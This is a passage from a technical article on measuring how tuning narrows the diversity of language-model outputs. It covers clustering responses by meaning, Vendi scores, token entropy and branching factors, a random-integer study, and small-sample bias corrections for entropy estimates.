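Response A can be close to B and B close to C while A is far from C, and a clustering algorithm has to resolve such cases. The widely used algorithm DBSCAN links neighbours of neighbours, so a chain from "gardening" through "growing vegetables" and "cooking vegetables" to "baking" could end up as one state. A low distance threshold splits paraphrases into separate states, and a high one merges different ideas on the same topic. Contradictory responses may also be close together, such as "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe", which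 share nearly all their words.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) tested several sorting rules on 131 questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the responses by meaning. The table covers the questions whose responses the person sorted into more than one state. Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs that the rule and the person both put together or both kept apart. Normalized mutual information runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well one sorting predicts the other.

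| Sorting rule | Pairwise agreement | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, language model | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Mutual entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Embeddings did about as well as entailment with a good threshold but much worse with a poor one, and a researcher without human labels can't tell whether a threshold is good. The test used very short answers and a single annotator, so it provides little evidence about how the methods compare on paragraphs.

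Embeddings take much less compute for large samples. A thousand responses need a thousand runs of the embedding network, compared with up to 999,000 runs of an NLI classifier.

### Language models and people as judges

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether one answer entailed the other. They preferred it to a specialized NLI model partly because its labels agreed well with those of human raters. Researchers can also give the judge a custom rule, such as "same main activity", which usually suits a diversity study better than strict equivalence of meaning.

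The errors depend on the instructions and on the judge. A judge asked whether two stories are "the same" may separate them because a character's name differs, or group them because both are about grief. Pairwise judging is also expensive. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score the overlap between stories, but sampled only 32 pairs from each set. A provider may also withdraw a commercial judge, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, which McCabe and colleagues had to replace with GPT-4o-mini.

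Solution strategies are particularly hard to sort. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) define a model's diversity in terms of the "approaches" it takes to a mathematical problem, such as induction or a telescoping sum. They concede that their automatic method for picking varied openings may not find truly distinct approaches.

Human coders usually work from a codebook, which defines each state and gives examples. They can consider context and purpose, so their labels serve as the standard for the automatic rules. But coders also make mistakes. One without the right expertise may merge two different proofs, and a tired one may group responses they would have separated an hour earlier. The work is also slow. McCabe and colleagues' annotator had to sort 13,100 answers even for their small dataset.

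### When a rule errs more on one model

A comparison between base and tuned models might still be valid if the sorting rule makes the same mistakes on both, but a rule that works better on one model's prose could distort it. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment rule against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two datasets, and it was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. When they raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words, and accuracy on 100 hand-checked cases fell to 61%. Base models ramble and wander off topic more than tuned ones, so a rule may well be less accurate on them.

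Suppose a base model and its tuned version each give 20 responses, spread evenly over the same four states. The true effective state count is 4 for both, so tuning removed no diversity. The sorting rule handles the tuned model's responses correctly, but it wrongly puts one response from each of the base model's states into a new state of its own. The base model now has four states with a share of 0.20 and four with a share of 0.05, which makes 6.6 effective states. As a result, tuning wrongly appears to have removed 39% of the diversity.

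The rule can also wrongly merge responses that express different ideas. If a tuned model opens every answer with the same polite sentence, embeddings may place its responses too close together, and the rule will merge ideas that it would otherwise have separated. This also exaggerates the loss of diversity from tuning. If the rule instead wrongly merged the base model's rambling responses, it would hide a real loss.

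To check for this, a researcher can draw pairs of responses from each model, mix the pairs, hide which model wrote them, and have at least two people mark each pair as same or different. The researcher can then measure, for each model, how often the rule splits pairs that people call the same and how often it merges pairs that people call different. A single agreement rate can mislead because most pairs may be different. If responses spread evenly over 20 states, about 95% of pairs are different, so a rule that never merged anything would agree with people about 95% of the time.

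The same problem affects agreement between the human coders. Cohen's kappa corrects for it with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two coders agree on 90% of pairs and each marks 10% as "same", they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

The researcher should also repeat the comparison at several thresholds, and with the responses in a different order if the algorithm depends on order. If the tuned model has fewer effective states than the original model at every reasonable threshold, it has probably lost diversity. If the difference appears at only one threshold, it may come from the sorting rule.

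### The Vendi score

The Vendi score avoids hard categories. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a similarity for every pair of responses, equal to 1 for a response and itself. For n responses, these similarities form an n × n matrix K. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

where the λs are the eigenvalues of K/n. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. As long as the similarity function never produces negative eigenvalues, which holds for cosine similarity between embeddings, the λs add up to 1 and can replace the state probabilities in the entropy formula.

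For two responses with similarity s, the matrix K/2 has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2, with eigenvector (1, 1), and (1 − s)/2, with eigenvector (1, −1). The score is 2 when s = 0 (both eigenvalues are 0.5), 1.75 when s = 0.5, 1.38 when s = 0.8, and 1 when s = 1 (the eigenvalues are 1 and 0). Two fairly similar responses therefore count as more than one response but fewer than two.

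The effective state count is a special case of the Vendi score. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that if similarity is 1 within a state and 0 between states, the non-zero eigenvalues equal the shares of the states. For the ten hobbies under the coarse rule, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the Vendi score is 3.6, the same as the effective state count. They also extend the score to the other Hill numbers; at infinite order, it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

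The score requires choosing a similarity function instead of a threshold, and that choice matters just as much. Suppose ten responses are all different, and an embedding network gives every pair a similarity of 0.6. One eigenvalue is 0.64 and the other nine are 0.04, so the score is 4.2. If another network gives every pair a similarity of 0.8, the score for the same responses falls to 2.4. The largest eigenvalue, 0.64 in the first case, also can't serve as a dominant-mode share, because no response occurs more than once.

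The Vendi score also depends on sample size. It can't exceed the number of responses, so it could never pass 16 in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, who computed it on 16 outputs per prompt. If every pair of responses has a similarity of 0.6, the score rises from 4.2 for ten responses to 12.1 for a hundred. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the entropy estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many responses. Vendi scores from different embedding networks or sample sizes are not comparable.

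Finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of responses per prompt. Most studies draw only a few dozen, so computing power is rarely an obstacle.

### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested whether automatic diversity measures detect differences in content. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt with content as varied as possible, then to choose one response and rephrase it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. The figures below are rank correlations between each measure and the type of set, where 0 means no relation.

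| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human diversity ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

People did best on all three tasks, though only slightly better than embeddings on replies. Tevet and Berant also tested which measures tracked changes in sampling temperature. The share of distinct word sequences did this better than people, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content. A measure that has only passed a temperature test may therefore be counting differences in wording rather than content.

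Embedding networks have improved since 2020, so the size of the gap is out of date. But Shypula and colleagues point out that developers typically train and test these networks on human writing, and that nobody has shown they work equally well on text from very different language models.

In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, people rated varied but badly written sets of responses as low in diversity, and they struggled with sets of more than ten. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge quality separately first, and collected ten ratings per set. If a base model writes worse than its tuned version, raters may underrate the base model's diversity and so understate how much was lost in tuning. Asking raters whether two responses belong to the same state leaves less room for this bias than asking how diverse a set is.

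The bias may have appeared again in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. The paper reports that one training method did relatively worse on human diversity ratings than on the automatic measure, possibly because its stories were poor. The human ranking matched the paper's own diversity measure better than it matched cosine distance, but this is weak support for that measure because there were only three methods to rank.

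Some researchers use language models for the ratings because human ratings are so expensive. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) does this and cites earlier work that found moderate agreement between model and human ratings. Moderate agreement makes model ratings a weak standard for validating other measures, especially if the model and the measure being validated make similar mistakes.

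*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared three automatic measures of diversity (a language-model judge, embeddings and word overlap) on 5,809 sets of ten responses. All three led to the same conclusions about which generation methods were more diverse, but they agreed less about individual sets, and the judge and word overlap agreed least. An average over many prompts is therefore safer evidence of narrowing than a single prompt's score, though the three measures could still share a bias towards one model's style.

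## Can the same quantities be computed from token probabilities?

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, and anyone who can read those probabilities can compute an entropy from them. This avoids the work of sorting responses into states, but for most responses it gives the entropy of the exact text rather than of the states, and one can rise while the other falls.

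### From one token to a whole response

Next-token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the model's distribution over its vocabulary at one step:

h(prefix) = −Σ p(v | x, prefix) × ln p(v | x, prefix)

where x is the prompt, the prefix is the response so far, and the sum runs over every token v. It is close to 0 when only one continuation is plausible, as after "The capital of France is", and higher after "My favourite hobby is".

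Next-token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its steps, so its surprise, ln(1/p), is the sum of the surprises at each step. Averaging over all the responses that the model might write gives the chain rule:

H(text) = average h at step 1 + average h at step 2 + average h at step 3 + …

Each average runs over the prefixes that the model itself would produce, weighted by their probabilities.

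Suppose a model gives two-token answers that start with "Go" (probability 0.8) or "Stay" (0.2). After "Go" it continues with "hiking" or "swimming", each with probability 0.5, and after "Stay" it always continues with "home". The entropy of the first token is 0.50 nats. The entropy of the second is 0.69 nats after "Go" and 0 after "Stay", for a weighted average of 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 nats. The two steps add up to 1.05 nats. The three complete answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy of this distribution is also 1.05 nats.

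A response that runs to hundreds of tokens has too many possible prefixes to list, so researchers sample some responses and add up the next-token entropies along each one. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of H(text). The method still needs samples, but each one provides a full next-token distribution at every step, whereas sorting a response into a category only adds one to that category's count.

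### Wording and meaning

Because a fixed sorting rule puts each text into exactly one state, the chain rule also splits text entropy into the entropy of the states and the average entropy of the wording within them:

H(text) = H(state) + H(text given state)

Token probabilities give the left-hand side, but the effective state count depends on H(state) alone.

Three hypothetical models that write very short stories show how much entropy computed from token probabilities can differ from entropy over the stories' endings. Each model is equally likely to produce any of its endings, and equally likely to use any of its wordings for a given ending.

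| Model | Endings | Wordings of each ending | H(text) | H(state) | H(text given state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 4 | 3.47 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Tuned, one ending | 1 | 64 | 4.16 | 0 | 4.16 |
| Tuned, fixed wording | 8 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |

The tuned model with only one ending has higher text entropy than the base model. The tuned model with fixed wording has 40% less text entropy but keeps all of the base model's endings.

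State entropy can't exceed text entropy, because H(text given state) can't be negative. If H(text) is 0.5 nats, there are at most e^0.5 = 1.6 effective states under any sorting rule. This limit is informative for answers of a word or two, but far too high to be useful for a page of prose.

### The 2023 dispute

In a March 2023 follow-up to janus's posts, Conjecture used next-token probabilities. It gave the same requests for a random integer to the base model code-davinci-002, to text-davinci-002 and to the RLHF model text-davinci-003, and examined the probabilities of the tokens from 0 to 100. Two of the four prompts came from janus, and two new ones imitated a Python session and a command line. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models across the prompts. The entropies were uncertain because OpenAI's interface returned only some of the token probabilities.

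A commenter doubted that this kind of test could detect what people meant by mode collapse, citing Paul Christiano's story about the model whose fiction always ended at a wedding party. The commenter argued that such a model might have ordinary or even high entropy at each token, because many odd things can happen before the wedding. Similarly, a grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves that all lead to victory. The commenter suggested measuring longer sequences or comparing embeddings of whole texts. The follow-up's author had already tried an OpenAI embedding model but gave up because it placed similar completions far apart.

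A random number from 0 to 100 was a single token in these models, so every token was a state and H(text given state) was zero. The follow-up's method was therefore suited to testing whether the RLHF model's choice of numbers was narrower on those prompts. It could not have detected the wedding parties, where H(state) falls but H(text given state) may not. The commenter offered an anecdote and personal impressions of the models' poetry. Both sides may have been right, but neither tested the commenter's claim by sampling many stories from each model and sorting them by ending.

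### The branching factor

Sequence entropy grows with length, so it is awkward for comparing responses of different lengths. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert it into an average number of choices per token, which they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H(text) / N)

where N is the number of tokens. If each step offered B equally likely tokens, there would be B^N possible texts. The effective number of texts is exp(H(text)), and setting the two equal gives the formula. A branching factor of 1.2 means that the model is close to certain at a typical step, but over 300 tokens it still allows 1.2^300, or about 6 × 10²³, effective texts.

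Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor for a prompt as follows:

1. Sample 50 responses at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, and use the truncated probabilities throughout.
2. For a short response, compute the next-token entropy at every step and take the average.
3. For a long response, average ln(1/p) over the tokens that the model actually chose. This needs one probability per step instead of a sum over the whole vocabulary. They recommend switching to this shortcut somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens.
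4. Average the results over the 50 responses and take the exponential.

The shortcut works because the surprise of the chosen token equals the next-token entropy on average. The surprise may be higher or lower than the entropy at any one step, but the gaps at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of their average over N steps shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Most of the experiments compare Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models with the tuned versions, on tasks that include exam questions, news articles and stories. The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times as high as the tuned models'. The gap was widest at the start of the response, at about tenfold (12 versus 1.2). One appendix gives 12 and 1.2 as averages, which doesn't fit the two-to-fivefold difference in the main results. The tuned models had been through all of post-training, so these ratios don't isolate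 the effect of RLHF.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then generally declined again. They conclude that the branching factor falls as models condition on their own growing text, and that tuning lowers it and makes its early decline steeper.

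This trend can distort a comparison between models that write at different lengths, because a longer response includes more of the later positions, where branching is lower. Yang and colleagues therefore used exam questions to compare reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, with ordinary tuned models at matched lengths. The reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length, so length alone did not explain the difference.

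Much of the drop after tuning may come from the opening words. In another experiment, Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each response, but a small tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly. Yang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that base models already contain narrow continuations, which tuning reaches by favouring stock openings such as "Sure". However, substituting words exactly where the base model is least certain may lower the branching factor by itself, which weakens this evidence.

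Sampling settings can make the difference between base and tuned models nearly disappear. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, on science and mathematics questions, the branching factor was 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its tuned version. Even this small gap compounds with each token, so if both models wrote 300 tokens, the base model would have about a thousand times as many effective texts.

The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a set of responses has an entropy of 54.7 nats and each response is 300 tokens long, the branching factor is 1.20. If another tokenizer cuts the same texts into 400 tokens, it is 1.15. Longer tokens therefore give larger values, because the same entropy is divided by fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues state the opposite, but they are right that raw values from different model families aren't comparable. The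 ratio between a base model's value and its tuned version's avoids this problem as long as both use the same tokenizer.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the branching factor ignores whether two different token sequences mean the same thing. This is a serious limitation for counting states in long responses. In the 300-token example, eight equally likely story endings would contribute only 2.08 of the 54.7 nats. If tuning made every story end the same way and left the rest of the entropy alone, the branching factor would fall only from 1.20 to 1.19. A model that picks one of eight equally likely stories with its first token and then reproduces it word for word has eight effective states, but its branching factor is 1.007, almost the same as the value of 1 for a fully deterministic model.

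### Does token entropy track response diversity?

The range of wording and the range of meaning could still narrow together in practice. If they do, token entropy would be an easier substitute for sampling responses and sorting them. The evidence so far mostly concerns wording.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with RLVR in four separate runs. One run neither rewarded nor penalized entropy, two rewarded it at different strengths, and one penalized it. At intervals, they measured the model's average next-token entropy and the diversity of its answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. To calculate diversity, they divided the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) by the total number of n-grams for each n from 1 to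 5, then multiplied the five ratios.

Entropy and n-gram diversity had an average rank correlation of 0.88 over the four runs. Two quantities that both drift downwards during training will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the most useful run is the one with the stronger entropy reward, where entropy rose in the later stages and diversity followed a similar course. But n-gram diversity measures wording, and a model that solved every problem by the same method in different words would score well on it. The result therefore links token entropy to more varied text but doesn't show that the model used more solution methods.

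Yang and colleagues compared the branching factor with a similar n-gram measure across several models and tasks, and found that the correlation was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task. The n-gram measure also depends on response length, because longer texts repeat more of their word sequences. Jin and colleagues followed a single model on a fixed set of problems, which removes many of the differences in style and subject that affect comparisons across models.

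A sudden fall in token entropy during a training run is therefore a good reason to sample responses and look at them. But higher token entropy is poor evidence that one model has more states than another.

### When every answer can be listed

Token probabilities can give H(state) itself if the possible answers are few and short enough to list. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for requests for a random integer between 1 and N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. Each integer is a state, and its probability is

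P(n) = Σ [product of the token probabilities in the spelling] × P(stop after that spelling)

where the sum covers two spellings of the integer, with and without a space in front.

The stop factor is necessary because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Suppose a model writes "1" with probability 0.5. It then stops with probability 0.1 or writes "7" with probability 0.6, and after "17" it stops with probability 0.9. The correct values are P(1) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and P(17) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. Without the stop factor, they would be 0.5 and 0.3, and the 0.5 would include every answer that begins with 1. Ansari counted end-of-text markers and line breaks as stops, although a chat model might have continued on the next line.

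Adding up P(n) over the range gives the probability that the model produces a valid answer. Ansari divided each P(n) by this total, so the results describe the choice among integers when the model gives one. Ansari excluded models with a total below 0.10. One of these, the Mistral-7B base model, would otherwise have had the most uniform distribution in the study at N = 30, but it gave a valid answer less than 3% of the time.

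Ansari measured 18 open-weight model lines, 15 of which had a base and an instruction-tuned version that both gave usable answers. Base models received two worked examples followed by the request. Tuned models received the request in their chat format, with "Answer:" already in place so that the number had to come next. The main measure was the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, the share of probability that would have to move to make all N integers equally likely. It equals half the sum of |P(n) − 1/N|.

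At N = 30, all 15 tuned models were less uniform than their base models, and their distance from uniform was between 0.115 and 0.831 higher. Ansari also gives the entropy deficit, which is ln 30 minus the entropy, so the effective state count is 30 × exp(−deficit). For gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, the deficit rose from 0.051 to 3.398, so the effective state count fell from 28.5 to 1.00. The table gives base and tuned values, in that order, for five of the pairs, with effective counts calculated from the published deficits.

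| Model | Distance from uniform | Entropy deficit | Effective state count | Dominant-mode share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 → 0.966 | 0.051 → 3.398 | 28.5 → 1.00 | 0.060 → 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 → 0.946 | 0.137 → 3.294 | 26.2 → 1.11 | 0.069 → 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 → 0.784 | 0.038 → 1.929 | 28.9 → 4.36 | 0.044 → 0.407 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 → 0.520 | 0.029 → 0.806 | 29.1 → 13.4 | 0.045 → 0.190 |
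| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 → 0.260 | 0.059 → 0.208 | 28.3 → 24.4 | 0.057 → 0.070 |

The size of the loss varies enormously. Tuned gemma-3-4b answers 17 practically every time, while tuned SmolLM2-1.7B is still close to its base model.

The most likely number also varies between tuned models, and the base model doesn't predict it. After tuning, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.178, the highest of any integer, to 0.0004, and 15 became the most likely number. Tuned models were more consistent in which numbers they avoided. At N = 30, the typical base model gave 10 and 20 slightly more than the uniform probability, but the typical tuned model gave them only 6% of it. Tuned models almost never returned 1 or N, which base models already chose less often than other integers.

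Ansari could also separate the model's effect on concentration from the sampler's by applying top-p truncation to the calculated probabilities. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from uniform, so nearly all of the concentration was in the models' own distributions.

To check the method, Ansari drew 5,000 responses from Qwen3-0.6B at N = 30 and temperature 0.7. The probability of a valid answer was 0.150 by calculation and 0.144 in the sample. The most common integer was 15 in both, with a share of 0.579 by calculation and 0.587 in the sample. The distance from uniform was 0.71 by calculation and 0.73 in the sample, and sampling error would produce a gap in that direction. The agreement is good, but the check covers one model in one setting, and only about 720 of the 5,000 responses were valid.

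Using token probabilities removes sampling error, but other errors remain. A model whose vocabulary has a single token for 17 can also write it as "1" followed by "7". Ansari didn't score such spellings or measure their probability, so each P(n) is a lower bound on the probability that the model writes n. Rounding also has a small effect. Ansari ran many of the models on two machines with different number formats, and the most likely integer differed between machines in about 4% of the comparisons.

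These results look inconsistent with the 2023 follow-up, which found no clear pattern on a very similar task. The two studies used different models, and the follow-up gave its tuned models plain text to complete, whereas Ansari prompted tuned models in their chat format. Ansari also compared base models with finished instruction-tuned ones, so the 15 pairs don't show whether RLHF narrows the choice of numbers more than supervised fine-tuning does. In every usable pair, the choice narrowed over post-training as a whole, though several pairs come from the same developers and are not independent evidence.

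The calculation takes little compute, at most 200 short runs of the model at N = 100. It would suit any question with a short closed list of answers, such as a multiple-choice survey question. However, it requires the model's full probabilities, which developers of closed models don't provide. Ansari's models also all have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A request for a story or a weekend plan has too many possible answers to list, so its effective state count still has to be estimated from sampled responses, which introduces sampling error.

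## How wrong are the estimates when only a few responses are sampled?

Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. drew 16 responses to each prompt, and McCabe et al. treat ten as typical in work on semantic entropy. Samples this small tend to make the effective state count too low and the dominant-mode share too high. These errors are usually larger for more varied models, so estimates of how much diversity tuning removes are usually too low.

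Both errors come from the plug-in estimate, which treats the shares in the sample as the true probabilities. If nᵢ of n responses fall into state i, the plug-in entropy is the entropy of the shares nᵢ/n.

### Why plug-in entropy is too low on average

A state with a true probability of 0.05 contributes 0.150 to the entropy. In 36% of samples of 20 responses, the state doesn't appear, so the plug-in formula counts its contribution as zero. In 38% of samples it appears once, which gives the correct contribution. In the other 26% it appears more than once, and the formula overestimates its contribution. These overestimates don't fully offset the zeros, so the average contribution is 0.122.

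The same happens with other states because the curve of −p ln p bends downwards, so overestimating p by some amount adds less to the entropy estimate than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) applies Jensen's inequality to this curve to prove that plug-in entropy is never too high on average, whatever the distribution.

Rare states cause the most error because the entropy curve, −p log p, is steepest near zero. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (Bastos and Montalvão, 2025) simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 states and an entropy of 4.37 nats. Only 141 states appeared. The other 859 together had less than 5% of the probability, but they caused most of the shortfall in the plug-in entropy.

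The sample size also caps these estimates, as it does the Vendi score. Even if all n responses fall into different states, the plug-in entropy is only ln n and the effective state count is only n.

The distortion is mild when a model has few states. The base model in the earlier example has eight states and a true effective count of 6.5, and its tuned version has a true effective count of 1.6. With 20 responses from each, the average plug-in entropies correspond to effective counts of 5.4 and 1.4. The estimated loss of diversity is 73%, close to the true 76%.

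It is severe when a model has many states. The average number of different states in n responses, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) gives it, is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

because (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the probability that state i never appears. For 100 equally likely states and 20 responses, this comes to 100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 18.2. The average plug-in entropy is 2.87 nats, a count of about 17.6. A model with two equally likely states would have a plug-in count of about 1.95. The first model is really 50 times as varied as the second, but the samples suggest only about nine times.

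Only more responses per prompt or a correction can reduce this bias; adding more prompts can't. Averaging plug-in entropy over 500 prompts with 20 responses each makes the random error very small, but the average is still as far below the true entropy as it would be with fewer prompts.

### The leading bias term

The size of the bias follows from an identity. If p̂ᵢ is the share of state i in the sample, then

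plug-in entropy = −Σ p̂ᵢ ln pᵢ − KL(p̂ ‖ p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sample shares from the true probabilities. Each p̂ᵢ equals pᵢ on average, so the first term on the right averages out to the true entropy. The bias is therefore exactly minus the average divergence. Let S be the number of states that the model can produce. When every state is likely to appear many times, 2n × KL roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of S − 1, and so

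bias ≈ −(S − 1)/(2n)

For the base model with eight states and 20 responses, the formula gives a bias of −0.175 nats, and the exact bias is −0.198 nats. By the same formula, keeping the bias to 0.05 nats, or about 5% of the effective count, requires 70 responses for 8 states and 990 for 100 states.

The formula fails when many states are likely to appear once or not at all. With 100 equally likely states and 20 responses, it gives a bias of −2.48 nats, but the actual bias is −1.74. The next term in the series, (1 − Σ 1/pᵢ)/(12n²), is −2.08, nearly as large as the first, and adding it makes the answer worse. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) points out that these later terms contain the unknown probabilities, so a researcher could not calculate them.

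*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that the bias can't exceed ln(1 + (S − 1)/n) at any sample size. In the example of 100 states, this limit is 1.78 nats, just above the actual bias of 1.74. The paper also shows that plug-in entropy is reliable in the worst case only if there are many more responses than states, so increasing the number of responses in proportion to the number of states isn't enough.

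### The dominant-mode share is too high

The plug-in estimate of the dominant-mode share is the largest share in the sample. Each state's sample share is correct on average, but the largest one usually belongs to a state that appeared more often than its true probability predicts. On average, the estimate is therefore at least as high as the true dominant-mode share.

With 100 equally likely states, the true share is 0.01. The largest share in 20 responses can't be below 1/20 = 0.05, and it equals 0.05 only if all 20 responses fall into different states. The probability of that is

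(100 × 99 × 98 × … × 81)/100²⁰ = 0.13

so the largest share is at least 0.10 with a probability of 0.87. A sample from a model with no dominant state will usually suggest that one state has at least ten times its true probability.

The error is smaller if there are few states. A model that divides its responses evenly between two states has a true dominant-mode share of 0.50, and the average largest share in 20 responses is 0.59. If one state has a probability of 0.90, it is nearly always the most common state in the sample, so the bias is negligible.

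A researcher can avoid the upward bias by splitting the sample in half, finding the most common state in the first ten responses, and measuring its share in the other ten. That share is an unbiased estimate of the state's probability. The chosen state may not be the true dominant one, so as an estimate of the dominant-mode share it is, if anything, too low on average. It is also noisier because it uses only ten responses.

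A model may produce other states even when every sampled response falls into the same one. Suppose all 20 responses fall into one state. If that state's true probability is q, the chance of this result is q²⁰, which equals 0.05 when q = 0.861. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of the model's probability could therefore belong to other states. If one other state had all of that 14%, the true effective count would be 1.5. If 50 states shared it equally, the count would be 2.6. With 100 responses in the same state, the upper limit falls from 14% to 3%.

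### Correcting one sample step by step

Suppose that 20 responses fall into nine states, with counts of 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The plug-in entropy is

ln 20 − (8 ln 8 + 4 ln 4 + 2 ln 2)/20 = 1.82

and the effective state count is e^1.82 = 6.2.

**Miller–Madow.** This correction adds back the leading bias term. George Miller's original version requires the true number of states, S. Because S is usually unknown, most researchers use k, the number of states in the sample:

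corrected entropy = plug-in entropy + (k − 1)/(2n)

Here the correction is (9 − 1)/40 = 0.20, so the entropy rises to 2.02 and the count to 7.5.

Since k can't exceed n, the correction is always less than 0.5 nats and raises the count by less than 65%. For the model with 100 equally likely states, it typically raises the count from 17.6 to only 27. Using the true S would be no better, because it would make the correction 2.48 nats and the count 209.

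*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies Miller–Madow to samples of only five completions, where the correction can't exceed 0.4 nats. It finds that the correction would change none of its decisions about whether entropy falls at every step of a chain of reasoning, and concludes that small-sample bias doesn't affect the main results. That conclusion is too strong, because five different answers give a corrected effective state count of 7.5 whether the model has ten states or ten thousand, so this check doesn't rule out a much larger bias.

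**Good–Turing coverage.** I. J. Good published this method in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the states that the sample missed. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to the wartime cryptography of Good and Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of states that appear exactly once, then

missing mass ≈ f₁/n and coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

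*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains that the missing mass equals the probability that the next response will belong to a new state. We can estimate this by removing each response in turn and checking whether its state appears among the other n − 1. The state is absent only if it appeared once in the full sample. The share of such responses, f₁/n, is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass for a sample of n − 1 responses.

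Six of the nine states appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 6/20 = 0.30 and the estimated coverage is 0.70. Skorski gives a formula for the typical error of this estimate, which is about 0.12 for these counts. For a sample of 20, the typical error is at most about 0.17, which occurs when all states are equally likely and there are slightly more states than responses. Estimated coverage is therefore least reliable for models with varied output, where it is most needed.

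**Chao–Shen.** Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen use the estimated coverage to correct the entropy in two steps. First, they multiply each share by the coverage to make room for the missing states. The shares of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.28, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.035. Then they divide each state's contribution by the probability that such a state would appear in the sample at all:

corrected entropy = Σ p̃ᵢ ln(1/p̃ᵢ) / [1 − (1 − p̃ᵢ)ⁿ]

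where p̃ᵢ is the reduced share. A state with a probability of 0.035 has only a 51% chance of appearing in 20 responses, so for every such state in the sample there is probably about one more that the sample missed. Dividing by 0.51 roughly doubles its contribution. The state with a share of 0.28 is almost certain to appear, and its contribution hardly changes.

The contributions of the three most common states are 0.357, 0.289 and 0.243, and each of the other six contributes 0.230. They add up to 2.27 nats, or 9.7 effective states.

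### Why the corrections disagree

The Miller–Madow correction depends only on how many states appeared. A sample with nine states of two or three responses each would get the same 0.20-nat correction, even though nothing in it suggests that states are missing. The Chao–Shen estimate depends heavily on the states that appeared once, which contribute 1.38 of its 2.27 nats in this sample.

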